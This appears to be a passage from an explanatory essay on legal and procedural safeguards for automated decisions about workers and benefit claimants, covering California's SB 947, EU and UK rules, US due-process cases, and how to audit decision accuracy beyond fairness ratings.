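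In April 2023, an Amsterdam appeal court ruled on dismissals by Uber, which had closed the accounts of several drivers after its systems flagged them for fraud. Uber maintained that staff had reviewed the cases, but the judges found that the human involvement was little more than symbolic, so Article 22 of the GDPR applied. No court has yet made a similar finding under SB 947, and California's courts will have to decide how much a reviewer must do to meet its requirement to "corroborate."

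The EU's Platform Work Directive goes further for people who find work through apps such as Uber. Only a human may decide to suspend or close a worker's account, or to end the contract. This protection also covers self-employed people, whereas California's legislators removed gig workers' account closures from SB 947 before passing it. EU member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. A driver in a country that missed the deadline will find it harder to rely on the directive against a private company.

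Britain has instead loosened its rules. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced its version of Article 22, and since February 2026 organizations there have been free to make serious decisions by software alone on most legal grounds. But they must tell people about the decision and allow them to comment, obtain human intervention and contest it. A British employer therefore has less need to justify automating a decision, and it is up to the worker to object. The older, stricter rule still applies to decisions that use sensitive information such as health data. That might help the dispatcher if she worked in Leeds, since a record of medical leave reveals something about her health, even if the company's formula treats it as ordinary absence.

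### A hearing before the money stops

The strongest right to a hearing in the United States comes from the Supreme Court's 1970 decision in Goldberg v. Kelly. New York City had stopped some residents' welfare payments and offered them a hearing only afterwards. The justices ruled that people must have a hearing before the payments stop, because an eligible person without other income may have nothing to live on while contesting the decision.

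In Goldberg v. Kelly (1970), the US Supreme Court specified what a hearing must include before an agency stops welfare benefits. The agency must give timely notice of its reasons. The recipient can speak in person, present evidence, question hostile witnesses and bring a lawyer at his own expense. An impartial official who took no part in the original decision must base the ruling on the evidence at the hearing and explain it. The Court held that written objections were not enough, partly because many recipients could not write them well. It wrote that the chance to be heard must be "tailored to the capacities and circumstances of those who are to be heard". A chatbot that speaks the claimant's language might meet that standard better than a form does, but it could not be the impartial official if it ran on the software that had proposed stopping the benefit.

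Six years later, in Mathews v. Eldridge, the Court declined to extend this right to disability insurance. George Eldridge had lost his benefit after officials reviewed his medical reports, and the justices decided that a full hearing afterwards was enough. They said that how much process the government owes depends on three things: what the person stands to lose, how likely the existing procedure is to produce a mistake and how much an extra safeguard would help, and what that safeguard would cost the government.

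Eldridge lost on all three factors. Disability insurance was not limited to the poor, so recipients might have other income. The decision relied mostly on doctors' written reports, which the Court thought less prone to error than judgements about a witness's honesty. Recipients could also see the file and answer in writing first. Hearings for everybody would have been expensive. The parties disputed how often officials were wrong, and the Court noted that reversal rates ran from 3.3 to 58.6 percent depending on which cases one counted, the same difficulty as with the insurers' overturn rates. It concluded that such statistics rarely settle whether a process is fair.

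The dissent pointed to harm that back pay could not undo. In the meantime, a lender had foreclosed on Eldridge's house, the family's furniture had been repossessed, and he, his wife and their children had to sleep in one bed.

Suppose the warehouse worker was already receiving his benefit when the stranger's wages appeared on his file, and the agency's software proposed to stop his payments. As a modest extra safeguard, he wants a letter naming the employer and the amount, and 15 days to reply before payments end.

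| What a court weighs | The benefit that software proposes to stop |
|---|---|
| What he stands to lose | His main income. The benefit has an earnings limit, so he probably has little else, which makes him more like the welfare recipients in Goldberg than like Eldridge |
| Risk of error, and value of the safeguard | High where software matches wages by name. The employer's name would let him spot the mistake in seconds |
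| Cost to the agency | One change to a template, two more weeks of payments, and staff time to read the replies |

In an invented example, software proposes to stop 1,000 benefits of $1,000 a month, and 100 of those decisions are mistakes. The 15 days cost the agency at most $500 for each of the 900 people it was right about, or $450,000 in total. If 60 of the 100 wrongly flagged people spot the error in time, and would otherwise have waited a year for a hearing, the letter preserves $720,000 in payments to people entitled to them. A judge would not do the sum this way, and an agency could reply that it eventually repays the $720,000 but may never recover the $450,000. But the figures leave out the evictions, and the agency's case would be weaker if the software made more mistakes.

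Automation changes two parts of the test. The risk of error is higher than a single case suggests, because one bad matching rule affects every file. Safeguards also become cheaper, because the agency only has to program a fuller letter once. Both changes favour giving people more process when software decides. An agency that bought the system to save on staff would therefore have a weak case for refusing to provide better letters because of their cost.

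The worker in the original example has a less certain claim, because the agency refused him before he received anything. The Supreme Court has never directly decided whether a first-time applicant has the same constitutional protection as someone whose payments stop. Several lower courts have held that applicants do have it if the law entitles everyone who qualifies to the benefit. Most benefit programmes offer applicants a hearing by statute anyway.

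Lower courts have already applied due process to decisions made with formulas. Idaho cut the Medicaid budgets of adults with developmental disabilities using a formula it at first refused to disclose, claiming it was a trade secret. A federal judge ruled in 2016 that the formula was too unreliable and that its use violated due process. Houston's public school district could dismiss teachers based on a private company's secret calculation of how much each teacher had improved pupils' test scores. A federal judge allowed the teachers' case to proceed in 2017 because they had no way to check whether their scores were right. The district settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they couldn't verify.

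The Houston teachers could bring that claim only because a public body employed them. A warehouse company could use the same secret formula on the dispatcher without violating the Constitution, so the wording of a statute like SB 947 matters a great deal to her.

### Somewhere to take a complaint

The notice under SB 947 must give a contact for "more information about the decision". It need not offer an appeal, and the contact does not need the power to change the decision. The law forbids an employer from using an output that its reviewer found to be wrong, but the review happens before the employer announces the decision, so the employee has had no chance to point out the mistake.

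Europe's platform workers have additional rights when a company restricts or closes their account. The company must give written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect. The worker can ask for a review, and the company must answer in writing within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the company must correct it or, where that is impossible, pay compensation. The GDPR's right to contest a decision is broader but vaguer, since it sets no deadline specific to these reviews and leaves organizations to design the procedure.

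Employees in California will also depend on officials to enforce SB 947. Earlier drafts let workers sue for damages themselves, but CalMatters' collection of the bill's versions, *SB 947* (2026), shows that legislators removed this right. Instead, the Labor Commissioner or a public prosecutor can seek court orders and damages, and CDF Labor Law lists reinstatement among the possible remedies. The fixed penalty is $500 per violation. If a company that laid off 400 people owed one penalty for each, it would pay $200,000, less than 1 percent of the $24 million a year such a layoff might save.

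Older laws may therefore matter more. A 2026 lawsuit alleged that Meta had used AI to choose people to lay off and had picked workers who were on leave. Meta denies this. Such a claim does not need a statute about AI, because US law already forbids employers to hold protected family or medical leave against someone, whether a manager or a formula does so. If the dispatcher's nine weeks were protected leave, her ranking was unlawful when the company calculated it.

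A worker may suspect the company but lack evidence. To find out how it made the list, she usually has to sue and ask the judge to order disclosure, and few people can afford to do that on a hunch. The notices in SB 947 would help most here, because an employee who knows that a system ranked her, and roughly on what data, can decide whether a lawyer is worth the money.

### What employers object to

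Newsom had vetoed a similar bill, SB 7, in October 2025. It would have required employers to warn staff and job applicants before using automated systems, and would have stopped them from relying mainly on customer ratings. In his veto message, he agreed that unregulated systems can hurt workers but objected to "unfocused notification requirements on any business using even the most innocuous tools". He also argued that legislation should address cases where customer ratings lead to unfair decisions rather than ban the practice.

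Business groups had made much the same case. In the California Chamber of Commerce's *Request for Veto* (2025), they objected that SB 7 covered low-risk software and employers of every size. They also opposed SB 947, and the Assembly committee quotes them as warning of heavy compliance costs, litigation over any misstep "for even the smallest of employers", and a chilling effect on tools that could help reduce bias.

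Legislators responded mainly by cutting provisions from SB 947. By the time the bill reached the committee, they had removed the requirements to give notice before use and to notify applicants, and they narrowed the bill further over the summer.

| | SB 947 in June 2026 | SB 947 as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Employees and independent contractors | Employees |
| Decisions covered | Discipline, termination, closing a worker's account | Discipline and termination |
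| Human check | Independent investigation | Corroboration, which can use the system's own data |
| What the worker can get | A copy of 12 months of data, with the output and the vendor's name | A description of the data |
| Predicting workers' behaviour | Banned for employment decisions | Banned only when used against workers for exercising legal rights |

The cost objection is now weak for large employers. If a reviewer earning $100 an hour spent an hour on each of 400 files, the checks would cost $40,000. The objection is stronger for a café with six staff and a scheduling app that scores lateness. The owner may not realize that the app counts as an automated decision system, and advice on whether she "primarily relied" on it could cost more than the $500 penalty. Exempting tiny firms would have avoided this problem but left their staff without the protection.

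A manager told to corroborate a fair system's output can bring back the favouritism that the system removed, and Choi and Chao's participants trusted AI partly because it bears no grudges. But SB 947 only stops the employer from using an output that nobody can support with evidence. It doesn't let the reviewer replace the software's choice arbitrarily, and a system that really does reduce bias should usually produce outputs that evidence supports.

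The unions that sponsored SB 947 relied on a 2025 poll by ResumeBuilder, in which 60 percent of managers used AI in major decisions about staff and a fifth of those let it decide without human input. It has much the same limits as the ResumeTemplates.com poll, but it suggests that sole reliance on software is common enough to be worth prohibiting. A stronger worry for the unions is that employers may find the final text easy to satisfy on paper. An employer that wants to avoid the notice can have a manager glance at each file and describe the software as one factor among many.

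The table sets out what a person can demand in each place.

| Where, and from when | Notice that software was used | Reasons or records | A human | A say before it takes effect | An appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California employees, SB 947 (July 2027) | Yes, if the employer relied on it primarily | Description of own data | Must corroborate | No | No, only a contact |
| New York employees (records: November 2026) | Only a question on layoff forms | See and challenge personnel records | No | No | No |
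| Connecticut employees and applicants (October 2026) | Yes, and on layoff notices | No general right | No | No | No |
| US public benefits, under the Constitution | Not as such | Yes | Impartial official at the hearing | Hearing for welfare, written reply for disability insurance | Yes |
| EU, GDPR (2018) | Yes, if software alone decides | Logic of the decision | On request | No | Right to contest |
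| EU, AI Act (in practice, December 2027) | Yes, for high-risk systems | Role of the AI and main elements | Oversight duty on the organization | No | No |
| EU platform workers (national law due December 2026) | Yes | Written, by the day it takes effect | Must decide to close an account | No | Review, with an answer in two weeks |
| UK (February 2026) | Yes, if software alone decides | Information about the decision | On request | No | Right to contest |

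## Can a procedure feel fair and still be unjust?

An employer could comply fully with California's new law and still lay off the dispatcher for having been ill. If the notice were kind enough, she might even rate the process as fair. In most research on procedural justice, her rating would count as a good result, because the studies measure what people think of a procedure, not how well it decides. An institution that wants better ratings can decide more carefully, or it can just try to make a better impression, which is usually cheaper.

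### The judge's robe

MacCoun, whose review calls procedural fairness a double-edged sword, describes a settlement conference that a collaborator attended. The lawyers had agreed on terms without their clients present, but the plaintiff wanted her day in court, and her lawyer feared she would refuse. So the judge put on a robe and seated her in the witness's chair in an otherwise empty courtroom. She told her story and accepted the settlement. On another occasion, an insurance executive asked MacCoun how to make clients' meetings with claims adjusters more formal so that fewer clients would contest the result.

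The settlement may have been good, but the ceremony would probably have worked as well for a bad one, since the lawyers had fixed the terms before she spoke.

Experiments support the same conclusion. Lind, Kanfer and Earley found that students valued speaking even after the experimenter had fixed their goal. They warned that the effect was even more likely where a decision-maker hides the fact that nobody will use what people say. Hildreth, Moore and Blader (2014) found in *Revisiting the Instrumentality of Voice* that having a say leads people to expect the result they hope for. A claimant could therefore leave a conversation with the agency's chatbot satisfied and wrongly confident of getting the result they want.

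Marxists use the term "false consciousness" for mistaken beliefs that lead people to accept arrangements that harm them. Fox (1999), in *Psycholegal Scholarship's Contribution to False Consciousness About Injustice*, argued that psychologists who study the law contribute to such beliefs. Some procedures look fair but aren't. Others follow every rule but can end only one way, as when an officer listens patiently to a claimant under regulations that make no allowance for a hospital stay. Fox adds that researchers who find that people care a great deal about procedure can start to assume that people should, and stop asking whether the results are just.

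Fox acknowledges the objection that the charge is patronizing, because the scholar claims to see what everybody else has missed. MacCoun suggests testing the charge by comparing what people believe about a procedure with what it actually does, which doesn't require researchers to decide for anyone what a just result would be. Suppose 70 percent of refused claimants believe that an officer read their statement, but the agency's own log shows that officers opened 5 percent of the statements. Most of the claimants who believe this are mistaken, whatever the researcher's politics.

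Fair treatment is also less likely to placate people who know the facts. In an experiment by Skitka and Houston that MacCoun describes, people who had independent evidence that a defendant was innocent thought a conviction unfair even when the trial had been run properly. A kind letter might win over the warehouse worker if it leaves out the employer and the amount, but it will not if it tells him that Harlow Foods paid him $2,000 a month.

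### What an agency owes a person it rightly refuses

Defenders of procedural justice can answer that fair treatment is more than a way to win compliance. Suppose the agency correctly refuses a man because his earnings are over the limit, so neither a review nor an explanation could get him the money. The agency would still wrong him if its officer sneered at him or wouldn't say why, because a public body has to answer to the people it has power over. *Why Care About Fair Legal Procedures?* (2024), on the blog of the American Philosophical Association, notes that explaining why procedures matter morally is harder than it looks. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) draws on the legal scholar Frederick Schauer's practical argument that having to give reasons disciplines officials and lets others review what they did.

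The reply is sound, but it doesn't excuse the robe. Respect includes not misleading people, so a kind letter that an agency designed to discourage valid appeals is disrespectful. *The Limits of Procedural Justice* argues that tactics for winning compliance need moral scrutiny as well as data, because otherwise nobody can tell manipulation from deference that people give for good reason. One workable test is whether the person would still accept the treatment after learning everything the institution knew. The plaintiff might have accepted it if the settlement was fair, but the claimant whose file listed a stranger's wages would not.

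Occasionally an institution can't have a reputation for both fair procedure and just results. *Perceptions of Fairness and Justice* (2012), which deals with criminal justice, concludes that in those cases the results should come first.

### Courtesy that costs nothing

The judge had to perform the ceremony in person. At fifteen minutes each, ceremonies for 10,000 refused claimants would take 2,500 hours, while a language model could write 10,000 sympathetic letters overnight for very little money. A detailed, considerate letter is therefore no longer evidence that a person took trouble over the case.

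An agency could mislead people without intending to. It could try five versions of its refusal letter and keep the one that produced the highest fairness ratings and the fewest appeals. Since even an empty reason raised ratings in Henning and Langenbach's experiment, that letter might well be pleasant but useless, and the team that chose it could honestly report that satisfaction had improved.

People may also assume that software is impartial. *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* (Tong, Jung and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which people looked to algorithms for objectivity and rated them as fairer when the decision favored them. The assumption is partly right, because a ranking formula has no personal dislike of the dispatcher. But it can also shield a biased system from scrutiny, and Choi and Chao found that reminding people of AI's biases removed its advantage.

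### Four things an auditor can check

Accuracy, consistency, freedom from group bias and the correction of errors don't depend on how anybody feels, and each needs its own test.

Accuracy is the share of decisions that are correct given the true facts and the rules. The most reliable way to estimate it is to decide a random sample of cases again. American unemployment agencies have done this for refused claims since August 2001 and were still doing so for 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 01-26* (2025). Under the department's *Benefit Accuracy Measurement Methodology and Program Description*, each state samples 150 refusals of each of three kinds: those based on past earnings, on why the person left the job, and on other conditions, such as being available for work. Investigators then check the facts again.

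*Workers Denied*, from the National Employment Law Project (NELP), an American advocacy group, reports that between 9 and 19 percent of refusals of unemployment benefits were improper over ten years. The rate varies widely by state. NELP's *Proposed Performance Standards for Equitable Access to Unemployment Insurance* (2023) reports that in 2020 an average of 17.7 percent of refusals based on past earnings were improper, compared with 45 percent in New Mexico.

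When a state re-checks 150 cases and the true error rate is 13 percent, its estimate can easily be off by 5 percentage points. In the 2024 figures, investigators did not interview the claimant in 56 percent of the refusals over past earnings, although claimants are often best placed to say that an employer is missing from the record.

The programme also calculates the rate of improper refusals twice, the second time leaving out those that the agency or an appeal had already corrected. The difference between the two rates shows how many errors the system corrects by itself.

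To test consistency, an auditor can give the same file to several officers, or run it through the software again with an irrelevant detail changed, and count how often the decision differs. Consistency is little evidence of justice on its own, since Robodebt applied the same wrong formula to everybody.

To check for group bias, the auditor should compare how often each group is wrongly refused, because a difference in overall refusal rates may only mean that fewer members of one group qualify. This takes a large sample, since a group that makes up a tenth of 150 cases supplies only 15. NELP notes that measuring improper refusals by race, gender or language would need more data than the states collect. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) proposes a check on single decisions, which estimates whether an applicant would have advanced if details that hint at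 race, sex or another protected trait had not lowered the score. If so, the check can send the case to a person before the rejection becomes final.

An audit helps people only if it leads to action. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026) describes New York City's bias audit rule for hiring software as ensuring that a procedure is followed while leaving remedies to other mechanisms.

### What appeals can prove

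Agencies already have evidence of some of their mistakes in the decisions they reverse. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a theoretical paper from Meta about removing social media posts, treats a decision that an organization reverses on the original evidence as an admitted error. The number of such reversals is therefore a minimum for the number of errors, no matter who chose to appeal.

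In their example, a platform that promised to be wrong no more than 3 percent of the time removes a million posts and reverses 47,000 of those removals. If each reversal corrected an error, at least 4.7 percent of the removals were wrong, so the platform missed its target, and this can be shown without sampling. The conclusion holds unless more than 36 percent of the reversals were made for other reasons, such as goodwill. Benefit agencies would have to exclude appeals that succeeded because of new documents, which may be a large share of successful appeals.

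A low count of overturned decisions doesn't show that the decisions were accurate, because an organization can lower the count by granting fewer appeals. The check also fails if the organization defines accuracy as the share of decisions that nobody overturned. American insurers now have to publish their refusal and overturn rates, but KFF found that the first reports gave "little insight" into what insurers refuse, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Public prior authorization data short on insight*.

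### Joining the audit to the survey

Several papers from 2026 try to connect formal measures of fairness with people's judgements. In *Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness*, Lindermayr, Cerrato and colleagues (2026) propose that a fair system must pass both a technical audit of the whole process and the judgement of the people subject to its decisions. The project is at an early theoretical stage. Its most important requirement is that those judgements be informed, because otherwise a charming letter could persuade people to approve a system that barely passed the audit.

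Tong and colleagues show why a formula can't replace the second test. They asked 85 people to rate imaginary cancer-detection systems that were equally or unequally accurate for two racial groups. People preferred equal accuracy when they had no reason to expect a difference. When separate models were already more accurate for one group, people often thought it fairer to keep the accuracy gap, but less so if it came from having collected too little data on the other group. The study recruited many participants through an engineering department and data science forums, so patients might judge differently.

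Measures of fairness also depend on whom an organization asks. Robledo Yamamoto, Mattei and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems*, used the distinctions between outcome, procedure and treatment to design measures for the software that recommends loans on Kiva, a charity for small lenders. They worked with nine Kiva employees who knew the trade-offs well, but with no borrowers. An agency that designed its measures this way could easily omit what refused claimants minded most.

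### Two agencies

Suppose two agencies each refuse 10,000 claims, and 2,000 of the refused claimants at each need a translator. One agency sends warm letters that give general criteria, and the other sends a blunt sheet listing every record it used. Suppose also that every successful appeal or override corrects a real mistake. All the figures in this example are invented.

| Measure | Warm letters | Blunt sheets |
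|---|---|---|
| Average fairness rating, 1 to 7 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| Refusals appealed | 2% (200) | 5% (500) |
| Appeals won | 20% (40) | 60% (300) |
| Proposed refusals that reviewers overrode | 1% (100 of 10,100) | 6% (600 of 10,600) |
| Appeal rate, people who need a translator | 0.5% | 5% |
| Appeal rate, everyone else | 2.4% | 5% |
| Errors in a random re-check of 500 refusals | 20% (100) | 4% (20) |

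The re-check shows that about 2,000 of the warm agency's refusals are wrong, against 400 at the blunt one, a difference far too large to be chance. After appeals, 1,960 wrong refusals still stand at the warm agency and 100 at the blunt one. A minister who read only the first four rows would still prefer the warm agency, because its claimants think it fair, few of them appeal, even fewer win, and its reviewers seldom disagree with the software.

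The error rate explains the other rows. Claimants at the blunt agency can see the records, so those with a stranger's wages on file appeal and win. Its reviewers caught 600 of the software's 1,000 mistakes. The warm agency's override rate was low because hardly anyone was checking, and its reviewers caught 100 of 2,100 mistakes.

Counting reversals would also mislead. If both agencies had promised to be wrong no more than 2 percent of the time, the 3 percent of decisions reversed on appeal at the blunt agency would prove that it had broken its promise, but the 0.4 percent reversed at the warm one would not prove that it had.

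The differences in appeal rates between groups are a warning sign, and the re-check can show whether error rates differ too. Suppose that 100 of the warm agency's 500 re-checked files belong to people who need a translator, and that 40 of those decisions are wrong, compared with 60 of the other 400. People who need a translator then face an error rate of 40%, compared with 15% for everyone else, and they are also the least likely to appeal. Agarwal and colleagues make the general point that groups who appeal less get less protection from any measure that relies on appeals.

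The survey is still useful. The warm agency could tell a random half of its refused claimants what the re-check found, then ask all of them how fair the process was. If ratings fell from 5.4 to 3 among those who were told, the original score depended on claimants not knowing the result.

### Rejecting the better system because it feels cold

An agency that relied only on the survey might replace the blunt system with the warm one, and leave 1,860 more people wrongly refused for every 10,000 refusals. An agency could realistically be tempted to do this, since the job seekers in Wang and colleagues' study valued human involvement about as much as cutting wrongful rejections from 30 to 10 percent.

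The blunt agency can add courtesy at low cost by having a language model turn its sheet into a considerate letter that keeps every record and amount. Officers can check the letters against the files. The warm agency would have to repair its wage matching and give its reviewers time to disagree with the software, which costs much more.

Claimants may call a system cold because it ignores something relevant, not just because of its tone. The dispatcher's ranking, for example, ignored the reason for her absences. Officials who dismiss every such complaint as irrational are as patronizing as the critics who diagnose false consciousness. The agency should ask refused claimants what the system left out, then use the next random re-check to see whether those omissions affected decisions. If they changed none, a better letter may be enough. If they changed many, the claimants found a fault that the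 auditors had missed.

People's views of a procedure also depend on when they are asked. MacCoun describes research by Tyler, Huo and Lind in which people chose among procedures beforehand based on which would get them the best outcome, but afterwards judged a procedure by how it had treated them. A survey sent with the refusal letter will therefore mostly measure how people felt they were treated. An agency choosing between two systems should also ask people who have not yet applied, after showing them each system's error rate.
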